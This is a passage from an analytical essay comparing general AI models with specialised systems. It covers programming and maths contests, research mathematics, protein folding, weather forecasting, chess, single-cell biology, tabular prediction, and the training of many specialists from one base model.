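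To make o1-ioi, they first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. Then they designed a strategy for using it:

1. Split each contest problem into its subtasks, which earn points separately.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has written, and group together those that give the same outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a scoring formula tuned on problems from earlier olympiads.
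5. Submit the best-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The researchers measured the effect of each addition on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an earlier general model without reasoning training | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra programming training only | 1807 | 93rd |
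| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full hand-made strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-made strategy | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and about three quarters of that gain came from the hand-made strategy rather than the extra training. But o3 was rated another 510 points higher than the specialised model, o1-ioi. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a lead of *d* points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of games, so o3 would be expected to beat o1-ioi about 95% of the time.

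At the olympiad, o1-ioi's score depended on how many programs it could submit. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem, and a gold medal in 2024 required about 360 points out of 600. Competing live under these rules, o1-ioi scored 213, in the middle of the human field. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have earned about 156 on average. When the researchers raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just enough for gold. It could evidently write programs good enough for gold, but its strategy for choosing which to submit often missed them.

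When the researchers later gave o3 the same problems, it scored 396 within the limit of 50 submissions per problem. They generated about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work. When a correct answer was hard to recognise, it would write a slow but simple program that tried every possibility, then compare the results with those of its faster program. This checking replaced much of the selection procedure that the engineers had designed for o1-ioi.

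OpenAI had also trained o3 with much more computing than o1, so the experiment doesn't show that a generalist beats a specialist of the same generation. When the two were of the same generation, the specialised o1-ioi beat the general o1. El-Kishky and colleagues also did not report giving o3 the hand-made strategy, which might have raised its score further. Still, the next general model overtook o1-ioi in less than six months, whereas a specialised computer chip could once stay ahead of general ones for several years.

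### Specialised training still adds points

Engineers still specialise models for programming contests. In September 2026, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they had specialised two of the company's general models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-3-Ultra. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, and Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion.

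The team collected 22,000 contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger general model, write solutions that included its reasoning. They then trained the Nvidia models to imitate these solutions, a method called distillation. Nano also received reinforcement learning on programming, which added less than the imitation did. The table shows each model's results with one attempt per problem. The second contest is for university teams, and the third test is a benchmark of contest problems.

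| Model | IOI 2025 | University finals 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general version | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra, general version | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra, specialised | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general model they imitated | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM-5.2, another general model | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

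Specialisation brought Nano roughly level with the general version of Ultra, which uses 18 times as many parameters for each token. It helped Ultra much less. Specialised training may add less to a model that is already strong, but Ultra also had fewer training examples and no reinforcement learning on programming. Part of Ultra's gain may not come from the specialised training, because the team started from a version of Ultra with extra reasoning training rather than the version in the table.

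Both specialists beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the benchmark but scored lower than it on the two contests. When Ficek and colleagues had Ultra imitate GLM-5.2 instead, its IOI score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own 66.0%. Changing which general model it imitated therefore made a bigger difference than the first round of specialised training had. Much of such a specialist's skill comes from a generalist, so it provides only limited evidence for specialisation.

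The team got much higher scores by giving the models feedback over five rounds. In each round, the model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted 10 that differed from one another, and used the scores to improve its next attempts. With this method, Nano scored 468 points at IOI 2025 and Ultra scored 502, both above the gold-medal threshold of 438.

For IOI 2026, the team made changes specific to that contest, including a larger final round of 1,000 programs. The system competed unofficially during the olympiad, under the same time limit, ban on internet access and limit of 50 submissions as the students. It scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27. It ran on up to 760 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, which gave it far more computing power than any contestant had.

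The specialised model beat the best human, but Ficek and colleagues didn't run GLM-5.2 with the same five-round method, so we can't tell whether the specialist would have beaten the best general model. The contest-specific changes to the method may not have mattered. In later runs on the same problems with the standard method, Ultra averaged 521.7 and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so a single run at 535.4 is well within that range.

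### From a silver medal to gold

Specialised systems also led at first in mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and was trained by reinforcement learning on the proofs that passed. People first had to translate the olympiad problems into Lean, and some problems then took up to three days to solve, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

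A year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limits. Three former medallists graded the proofs. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), the model had no internet access and no mathematical software, and only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. Google DeepMind also scored 35, this time with a version of its general model Gemini.

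OpenAI stressed that its model was general. Alexander Wei, who led the work, said the model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" but through advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer thinking (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*). The company also said it had not trained the model specifically on olympiad tasks (The Decoder, *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*).

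Google described a more specialised model. It said it had given this version of Gemini extra reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data, access to a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and instructions that included general advice on olympiad problems. Unlike AlphaProof, Gemini was still a language model that could do many other things, but Google had prepared it for the contest.

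### Research mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI models began to solve problems that nobody had solved before, unlike olympiad problems, which have known solutions. They did so at a rate that left little basis for claiming that specialised systems had an advantage.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in subjects as far apart as sphere packing, group theory and quantum complexity. The company credited "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", and put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September. The public version may differ from the one that found the proofs, but both are versions of a product that OpenAI sells for general use.

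The same month, OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. The proof shows that they can, because a vortex can spiral inwards and speed up without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents working on the problem wrote about 130 billion tokens.

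On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, they came from the model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This time nearly every paper came from a single agent with a single prompt, and each result took about three hours of computing at the rate of OpenAI's best subscription. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

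By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute search. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, less than one six-thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes proof took.

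The papers cover most broad areas of mathematics. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Another proves that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question in mathematics at the time, would lower this bound to roughly *x*^(1/2). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis, discovered while working with Claude, the company's AI model. He also published millions of lines of Lean code to verify it. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*.

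Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979, appeared later that month. VP contains polynomials that a computer can evaluate efficiently using only additions and multiplications. VNP is a larger class, and the proofs show that its hardest members cannot be evaluated efficiently this way. The permanent is one of these hardest polynomials. One of OpenAI's ten earlier results had set a lower limit on the work needed to compute it, which for one type of calculation grew roughly as the fourth power of the problem's size. The new proofs show that the work grows faster than any fixed power.

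*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean code. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own proof within about four hours of Anthropic's. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at several important steps.

### How general were these models?

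Companies have disclosed less about their models as the results have become more impressive.

| System | Result | What the developer has said about specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Olympiad silver, 2024 | Built for mathematics |
| Gemini | Olympiad gold, 2025 | General model with extra mathematical training |
| OpenAI's experimental model | Olympiad gold, 2025 | General-purpose methods and no training specific to the olympiad |
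| Internal version of Astra | Ten research results, 2026 | Version of a general product |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts, 2026 | Not stated |
| Internal research model of Claude | VP ≠ VNP, 2026 | Described only as a research model |

In the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI says its unreleased model did exceptionally well on its benchmarks, "including mathematics". That wording suggests the model has abilities beyond mathematics, and the agents could also run code and read stored web pages. But the company doesn't say how much of the training was mathematical. Anthropic's description of its Claude model fits either a general model or one tuned for proofs.

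Among the 2026 research results, Astra's are the best evidence about generalists, because OpenAI sells the model for general use and outsiders can test it on other work. An unreleased model could have become worse at law or medicine while learning mathematics, and nobody outside the company would know.

### Why general models caught up

More computing is the explanation with the most direct support. GPT-4 used more than BloombergGPT, and o3 used more than o1. Giving a model more time to work on a problem also helps. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, told Scientific American that letting it work for hours instead of minutes brought surprising gains.

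General models have an advantage because customers in finance, medicine and programming all help to fund the next one, much as buyers with many different needs once funded better CPUs. A model for finance alone would have to recover the same cost from a single industry. Computing power doesn't favour breadth by itself, since a developer could spend just as much on a specialist.

It is harder to say how much learning one subject helps with another. El-Kishky and colleagues found that reasoning models also got better at fixing real software, where they had no contest strategy to rely on, but that is still programming. The controlled comparison of agent skills in the previous section suggests that learning one task can help with related ones, but it doesn't show that reading medical research makes a model better at number theory. A direct test would spend Astra's training budget on a second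 model that learns only mathematics and just enough English to understand the questions. That would be very expensive, and few customers would want the resulting model.

The evidence is clearer that general training can teach a model the techniques used in specialised systems. One example is the slow checking program that o3 learned to write. Another is splitting olympiad problems into subtasks. Engineers did this by hand for o1-ioi, whereas Ficek and colleagues gave their models the whole problem and let them decide which parts to attempt. They found that the models needed far fewer programs as a result.

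Lean is perhaps the best example. AlphaProof could work only in this language and needed people to translate problems into it. By 2026, writing Lean was one of the general model's many skills. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. General models still rely on Lean's highly specialised proof checker to confirm that a proof is valid, but the checker doesn't help them find one.

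### Is a model trained for contests partly a specialist?

A "general" model trained on enough contest problems is arguably a specialist. OpenAI's account of its olympiad model partly supports this view. Wei, who belonged to a team called MathGen, described the project as a "mad dash" to do well at the olympiad, and Hsu said it had been inspiring "to push specifically for that". The final sprint took three researchers two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Methods can still be general when the examples are mostly mathematical, but The Decoder reported complaints from critics that OpenAI had not disclosed its training data. It is also open to doubt how general o3 is, since it needed no hand-made contest strategy but had plenty of reinforcement learning.

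The objection works well against the claim that these models excel at mathematics *because* they are broad. If a company trains a general model on a large number of mathematical problems, its success may owe more to those problems than to everything else it has learned. The objection is much weaker as a defence of the claim that specialists always win. As LeCun and others use the idea, a specialist gains its advantage by giving up other tasks. A model that is trained as heavily on mathematics as a specialist, but can still write software and answer legal questions, has not given up those other tasks.

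Research results are also less open to the charge than contest results, because a developer can train a model on thousands of old olympiad problems that resemble the next ones, but not on the solution to a problem nobody has solved. The developer can still concentrate on mathematics in general.

A more serious limit is that mathematics and programming are unusually easy to grade. A computer can run a program or check a Lean proof, so developers can reward correct answers millions of times without asking an expert. OpenAI's olympiad team also learned to grade proofs written in English, and hoped to use the same methods in other fields. But a treatment plan may take years to prove right or wrong, and even then doctors may disagree about why. The mathematical results are therefore weak evidence that a general model would beat a well-funded specialised medical model. Direct comparisons in medicine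 are more relevant, and general models have led by smaller margins in those.

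## Proteins, weather and chess: the case for specialised systems

General language models have overtaken specialised systems in mathematics and programming, but specialised systems still lead in predicting protein structures, forecasting the weather and playing chess. These three fields are the strongest evidence that a system must be specialised for a task to be the best at it.

### Protein structures

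A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the main contest for predicting these shapes, with a typical error of about the width of an atom.

AlphaFold 2's designers built in knowledge of evolution and geometry. The system searches databases for related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If a change at one position usually comes with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because one mutation has to compensate for the other. The network also keeps a table of how every pair of amino acids is related. It updates this table three amino acids at a time, since the three distances between them must be able to form a triangle.

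Newer systems need less built-in geometry, and some use the same kind of transformer as language models. Alignments, the sets of lined-up sequences, still help. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared current systems by TM-score, which measures how well a predicted shape matches the true one on a scale from 0 to 1. On 334 proteins, the 2026 system OpenDDE scored 0.938 with alignments and 0.438 without them. The drop probably overstates the value of alignments, because ESMFold scored 0.869 without them by relying on a language model trained only on protein sequences.

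Liu and colleagues also asked four general chat models to write the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. The table gives average scores on the same proteins.

| System | Average TM-score |
|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.16 |
| A random chain | 0.14 |

The chat models were barely better than chance. Formatting was not the problem, because 707 of their 720 answers were readable.

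The main purpose of *Calpha* was to put protein folding inside a general model. It connected Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to two specialised networks. One reads the protein's sequence, and the other turns Qwen's internal representation into a structure. The combined system scored 0.808 on the 334 proteins. A simpler system that connected the two networks directly, without Qwen, scored 0.822. The two systems were trained differently, so Qwen may not have caused the gap, but there is no sign that it helped.

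Learning about proteins also lowered Qwen's accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, which looks like negative transfer. However, the same group had reported the opposite two months earlier. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on questions about the shapes of 1,000 proteins, and its average on ten reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 48.3%. Similar training with shuffled answers brought no gain, so the model seems to have learned something useful from the real structures.

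The two experiments differed in how much they retrained the model, as well as in their tests. The *Calpha* team changed all of Qwen's parameters over 2 billion tokens, most of them about proteins. The researchers in the earlier experiment left the original parameters alone and trained a small set of added ones. When they varied the number of proteins from 50 to 4,000, the gain in general reasoning peaked at 3.7 percentage points with 2,000 proteins. *Calpha* used about 85,000 protein chains. Protein training may therefore help a general model in small amounts but displace other knowledge in large ones.

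### Weather forecasts

Since the 1950s, forecasters have relied mainly on programs that solve the equations of physics for the atmosphere. In 1992 major weather centres began running such a program many times with slightly different starting conditions, according to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). The set of results is called an ensemble, and its spread shows how uncertain the forecast is.

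Learned forecasters are neural networks that predict the weather without solving these equations. They train on reanalysis data, a reconstruction of past weather. To make it, a weather centre reruns a physics model over previous decades and keeps correcting it with old measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations. This produces a complete record of the atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements. Google DeepMind's GraphCast trained on 39 years of this record. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It repeats this step forty times to make a ten-day forecast, using its own predictions as input for later steps.

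DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was more accurate than the leading physics model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 measures. Each measure combined a variable, an altitude and a time ahead. DeepMind's next system, GenCast, produces ensembles and beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, however, describes the two approaches as comparable in skill. GenCast makes a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one AI chip, while a physics ensemble takes hours on a supercomputer.

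Weather services now use learned forecasters in their daily work. ECMWF has run one alongside its physics model since 25 February 2025, and it delivers forecasts sooner than the physics model does (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). Germany's weather service launched its own in March 2026 (*AICON*, 2026). Learned systems also do well at predicting the weather several weeks ahead. In ECMWF's live competition for such forecasts in autumn 2025, a machine-learning entry came first for every variable and lead time. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the entry beat the physics models of six government agencies and the systems of 34 other teams.

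The learned forecaster and the physics model are both specialists. The learned forecaster has less knowledge of the atmosphere built in, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson, but it works only on weather. It also depends on physics models, which produced its training data and usually help estimate the starting conditions for each forecast.

The nearest thing to a generalist is a model such as Microsoft's Aurora, which its developers trained on many kinds of data about the Earth and then adapted to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone paths and ordinary weather. It outperformed existing operational systems on these tasks, so breadth within the Earth sciences need not prevent a model from performing best.

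General language models do not compete at producing global weather forecasts directly. GraphCast represents the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about 1.04 million points, or 236 million numbers in total. Writing out one such snapshot as text would take at least 236 million tokens, far more than a chat model can read at once.

### Chess engines and language models

The strongest chess player is Stockfish, a free program that searches possible moves and uses a small neural network to judge the resulting positions. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other, rated version 17.1 at 3792. Stockfish's developers have since released version 19, which they say is up to 44 points stronger than version 18.

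Language models are much weaker than Stockfish, although their ratings depend on the test. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. Neither is its developer's newest model. On another leaderboard, listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1869. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable. If they were, Stockfish's lead of about 1,600 points over Gemini would give Gemini about one point in 10,000 games, on average.

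The gap has probably narrowed. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model tested, an OpenAI reasoning model, had a rating of about 758, not much better than an average player. In December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), whereas the two best human players each solved 75% of a sample.

Language models also use far more computation for each move. Sereda, in *LLMs and path autonomy*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude play each other, and they used up to about 25,000 tokens on a single move. In the second game GPT-5.5 used up its allowance, started making random moves and lost.

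By comparison, the network in Leela Chess Zero, another free engine, has 240 million parameters and reads the board as 64 squares. At about two operations per parameter for each square, it needs about 31 billion operations to choose a move without searching ahead. Developers don't publish the size of models such as GPT-5.5, but if one uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a move of 25,000 tokens would take 5 quadrillion operations. That is about 160,000 times as many as the Leela network needs, and the move would probably be worse. Stockfish is stronger still, and its developers say it beats any human even on old or cheap computers.

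General language models play chess badly, probably because chess makes up very little of their training. Their architecture does not explain it, since *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports an estimated rating of 2630 for a Llama language model trained on chess alone. A developer could add more chess to the training, but few customers would pay for a chatbot that plays chess well when Stockfish is free.

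### Broad models of cells against simple baselines

In these three contests, narrow systems competed against language models that had little relevant training. Single-cell biology provides a different test, because researchers there trained broad models on data from the field itself. Models such as scGPT and Geneformer learned from measurements of how active thousands of genes are in tens of millions of single cells. Their developers hoped the models could predict what happens when an experimenter switches a gene on or off.

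Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these foundation models and two other deep-learning models with much simpler methods. None of the seven did better than the simple methods.

When an experiment changes two genes at once, one baseline just adds up the effects of changing each. Suppose that switching off gene A lowers the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and switching off gene B raises it by 1. The baseline predicts that switching off both will lower it by 1. To predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody has changed before, another baseline uses the formula

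predicted activity = **G** **W** **P**ᵀ + **b**.

**G** holds a short list of numbers describing each gene, **P** holds a similar list for each change, and **b** is each gene's average activity in the training data. Fitting the baseline only requires finding **W**, a table of weights that connects **G** and **P**.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models at this task. *Systema* tested an even simpler baseline, which predicts that every new change will have the average effect of the changes already tried. Across ten datasets, it performed about as well as scGPT and two other established models. Many changes have similar effects, such as putting the cell under stress, so a model can score well without learning what any particular gene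 does.

More recent benchmarks have found measures on which the foundation models do better. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, lists both kinds of result and concludes that "the jury is still out". Together, the benchmarks provide little evidence about whether breadth harms performance, because nobody compared a broad model with a narrow one of the same design. They do show that breadth gives no advantage when the extra data lack the information the task requires. Data from millions of undisturbed cells may show which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control the others.

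### Tables and time series

Broad models have done much better with tables, such as a bank's records of its borrowers. For years the best way to predict a missing column was to train decision trees on that one table, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Engineers used popular programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and tuned the settings for each table.

A tabular foundation model is a single network that handles any table. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained entirely on artificial tables that a program generated. Given a real table, the model uses the rows with known answers as examples and predicts the answers for the rest, without changing its parameters.

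Such generalists now lead on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables, and BeyondArena, which has 142 tables and includes harder cases, such as predicting later rows from earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues report the October 2026 standings for both benchmarks, which use Elo ratings.

| Model | Type | TabArena | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causilo | Foundation model | 1,780 | 1,329 |
| TabAbax | Foundation model | 1,676 | 1,238 |
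| LightGBM, tuned | Trees trained on each table | 1,411 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Trees trained on each table | 1,359 | 1,113 |

By the Elo formula, Causilo should beat tuned LightGBM on about 89% of TabArena's tables and 74% of BeyondArena's. The generalists still lead on BeyondArena, the harder benchmark, but by a smaller margin. A few other foundation models rank higher than Causilo on both benchmarks.

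The results also hold in banking. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared CatBoost with the foundation model from *TabPFN-3* (2026), a paper LeCun co-authored. The foundation model beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets at predicting which borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 at predicting how much the lender would lose.

Training TabAbax took roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, far more than anyone would use to train tree-based models on a single table, but the trained model can be used on many tables. It has only about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Although it handles many different tables, it is still a specialised AI system because it can't generate text. Whether it counts as a win for breadth depends on whether each table is considered a separate task.

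In 2025, tuned conventional methods were still competitive at forecasting time series, such as sales or electricity demand. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 28 datasets, programs built separately for each dataset beat every entry on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, including foundation models. Although a general language model wrote these programs, most of them used decision trees or split a series into trend and seasonal parts.

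### Why specialists keep their lead in some fields

Mathematics also has a precise target, yet general models took over there, so a precise target cannot be what keeps specialists ahead. More importantly, mathematics is written in words and symbols, so a language model starts with much of what it needs. Protein coordinates and atmospheric measurements are numbers whose meaning depends on their position in space, and such data are rare in ordinary text. What a language model learns from books and web pages is of little use for predicting them, so the shared fraction *s* in the first section's budget formula is close to zero. In *Calpha*, for example, a structure predictor scored 0.347 with Qwen's representation of a protein, taken before any protein training, and 0.346 with only the sequence of letters.

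Built-in structure lets a specialist learn more from the same data. A network designed so that rotating a protein doesn't change its predicted shape doesn't need to learn this from examples. The success of plain transformers such as SimpleFold suggests that this advantage may shrink as datasets grow.

Limits on time and cost also favour specialists. A chess player has minutes for a whole game, and a weather forecast loses value with every hour of delay. A language model that reasons at length could be too slow even if its answers were good. The extra time is like the energy that general-purpose chips waste on overhead, except that on these tasks the general model usually gives a worse answer as well.

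### A general model that writes specialist software

A general model can run Stockfish or a protein predictor and report the result, or write a new program for the job, instead of doing the task itself.

The programs that won on GIFT-Eval came from a system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) at Google describe how it works. A language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives a description of a task, some data and a way to score solutions. It writes a program, and the system runs the program and records its score. The system then picks one of the programs written so far and asks the model to improve it. It picks the one with the highest value of

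*r* + *c*√*N* / [*n*(1 + *v*)],

where *r* is the program's rank among the *n* programs so far, scaled so that better programs have higher values, *v* counts how often the search has visited the program and its descendants, *N* is the total of these visits, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours good programs and the second favours neglected ones. This lets the search return to an earlier idea when the current one stops improving.

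Aygün and colleagues tried ERA on a problem in single-cell biology. Measurements from different laboratories differ for technical reasons as well as biological ones, and scientists have written nearly 300 programs to remove the technical differences. Aygün's team ran 87 searches, starting from summaries of published methods, combinations of two methods, or ideas suggested by other AI tools. Forty of the resulting programs beat every published method on a public leaderboard, and the best improved on the top published score by 14%.

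ERA also wrote programs to forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19. Over the 2024–25 season, their average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. The comparison was somewhat unequal because ERA's programs made their forecasts after the season. They used only data from before each forecast date, but the researchers took the May 2025 version of those data, which may have included corrections that the experts did not have at the time.

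Human experts supplied many of the ideas ERA used. Its best single-cell program combined two published methods, using one to correct the data and then the other to find similar cells. ERA found this combination on its 429th attempt. Ten of the 14 COVID-19 strategies that beat the official ensemble in a shorter test also combined existing approaches. A specialist could fairly object that ERA built on decades of other people's work, though human scientists do the same.

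The method works only when a computer can score each attempt quickly. Its results also depend on the language model it uses. In a test on influenza forecasts, where lower is better, ERA scored 93 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Progress in general models can therefore produce better specialised programs without anyone training a specialised model.

### Does the tool deserve the credit?

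Defenders of specialisation can reply that the peak ability still comes from the specialised tool. Their best example is Queen, a chess model built by Bhaskar and colleagues that joins the Leela network to a small general language model so that it can explain its moves in words. Queen's rating is 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the Leela network alone is rated 2987, while the language model alone is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

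The language model added explanations but made the chess network about 290 points weaker. The 514 figure is less informative because the researchers had trained the language model to rely on the network, and removing a part that a system relies on usually makes it much worse. *Calpha* fits the same pattern because its structures came from a specialised network, and passing them through Qwen did not improve them.

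This reply is correct that a narrow program does the final calculation in each case, and does it better or more efficiently than a language model could. But the argument that a general AI must lose to specialists is about whole systems, and Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a general AI can contain a specialist.

If a tool is freely available, using it gives neither the generalist nor the specialist an advantage. A general AI that runs Stockfish plays as well as a chess company that runs Stockfish, apart from the small overhead of passing moves back and forth. The specialist keeps its lead only if it has a tool or data that the general AI can't obtain, such as a bank's private records or a drug company's unpublished results.

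The general AI can do better than the existing tool only by improving it, as ERA did for single-cell data. The improved tool is then no longer evidence for specialisation, because a generalist made it. The narrow program is still better at its task than the language model that wrote it, just as a calculator is better at arithmetic than the engineers who designed it.

Aygün and colleagues did not try to beat the best programs for protein folding, global weather or chess. Those programs would be harder to beat because experts have refined them for years and are still improving them. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than version 17, and version 19 added up to 44 more. If a general model wrote a better engine than today's Stockfish, Stockfish's human developers might overtake it by their next release.

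## One base model copied into many specialists

A general model can write specialised software, but its developer can also turn the model itself into specialists. Training the base model usually takes most of the computing. The developer can then copy its parameters quickly and train each copy further in a different field. A tradeoff may still stop any one copy from being the best at everything, but the developer can keep a separate copy for each field and so have specialists at both ends of the curve on Levins's graph.

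Organisms and firms can't turn one generalist into many specialists nearly as fast. The bacteria in Lenski's experiment took thousands of generations to specialise, and no line could acquire another line's improvements. A firm that wants to enter a second industry has to hire people or buy a company, and its best engineer can work in only one place at a time. AI developers can also reverse the process by combining several specialists into one model that keeps most of their skills.

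### How DeepSeek trains and combines specialists

The Chinese company DeepSeek has described this process for two of its models. For V3.2, released in December 2025, it used a large amount of reinforcement learning to train each of several copies of one base model as a specialist. The specialists covered six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent work, coding as an agent and searching as an agent (DeepSeek, 2025). They then produced training examples in their own domains, and DeepSeek trained a single model on all of these examples. DeepSeek reports that this model was only marginally worse than the specialists and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

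DeepSeek also trained an experimental variant, Speciale, only on reasoning data. Speciale outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5, which the general V3.2 roughly matched. Specialisation may not be the only cause of this gain, because training also penalised Speciale less for long answers, so it could reason for longer.

For V4, DeepSeek (2026) kept the specialists and changed how it combined them:

1. Copy the base model once for each domain.
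2. Train each copy on good examples from its domain.
3. Give it reinforcement learning with rewards designed for that domain.
4. Have one student model answer questions from all the domains.
5. Have the expert in each question's domain grade every token of the student's answer.
6. Adjust the student's parameters to improve its grades.

Steps 4 to 6 are on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own answers instead of the expert's. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades the beginner's own moves, while reinforcement learning usually gives only the result of the game. The more detailed feedback reduces the computing needed. According to McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI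 Models*, on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours to reach 70% on a mathematics contest, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. However, it requires a teacher that is already trained.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, write the grade for one token as

grade = ln(expert's probability of the token) − ln(student's probability of the token).

Suppose the student gives the word "therefore" a probability of 0.4 in a proof and writes it. If the expert gives it 0.8, the grade is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to write it there. If the expert gives it 0.04, the grade is ln(0.04/0.4) = −2.3, and training makes the student less likely to write it there.

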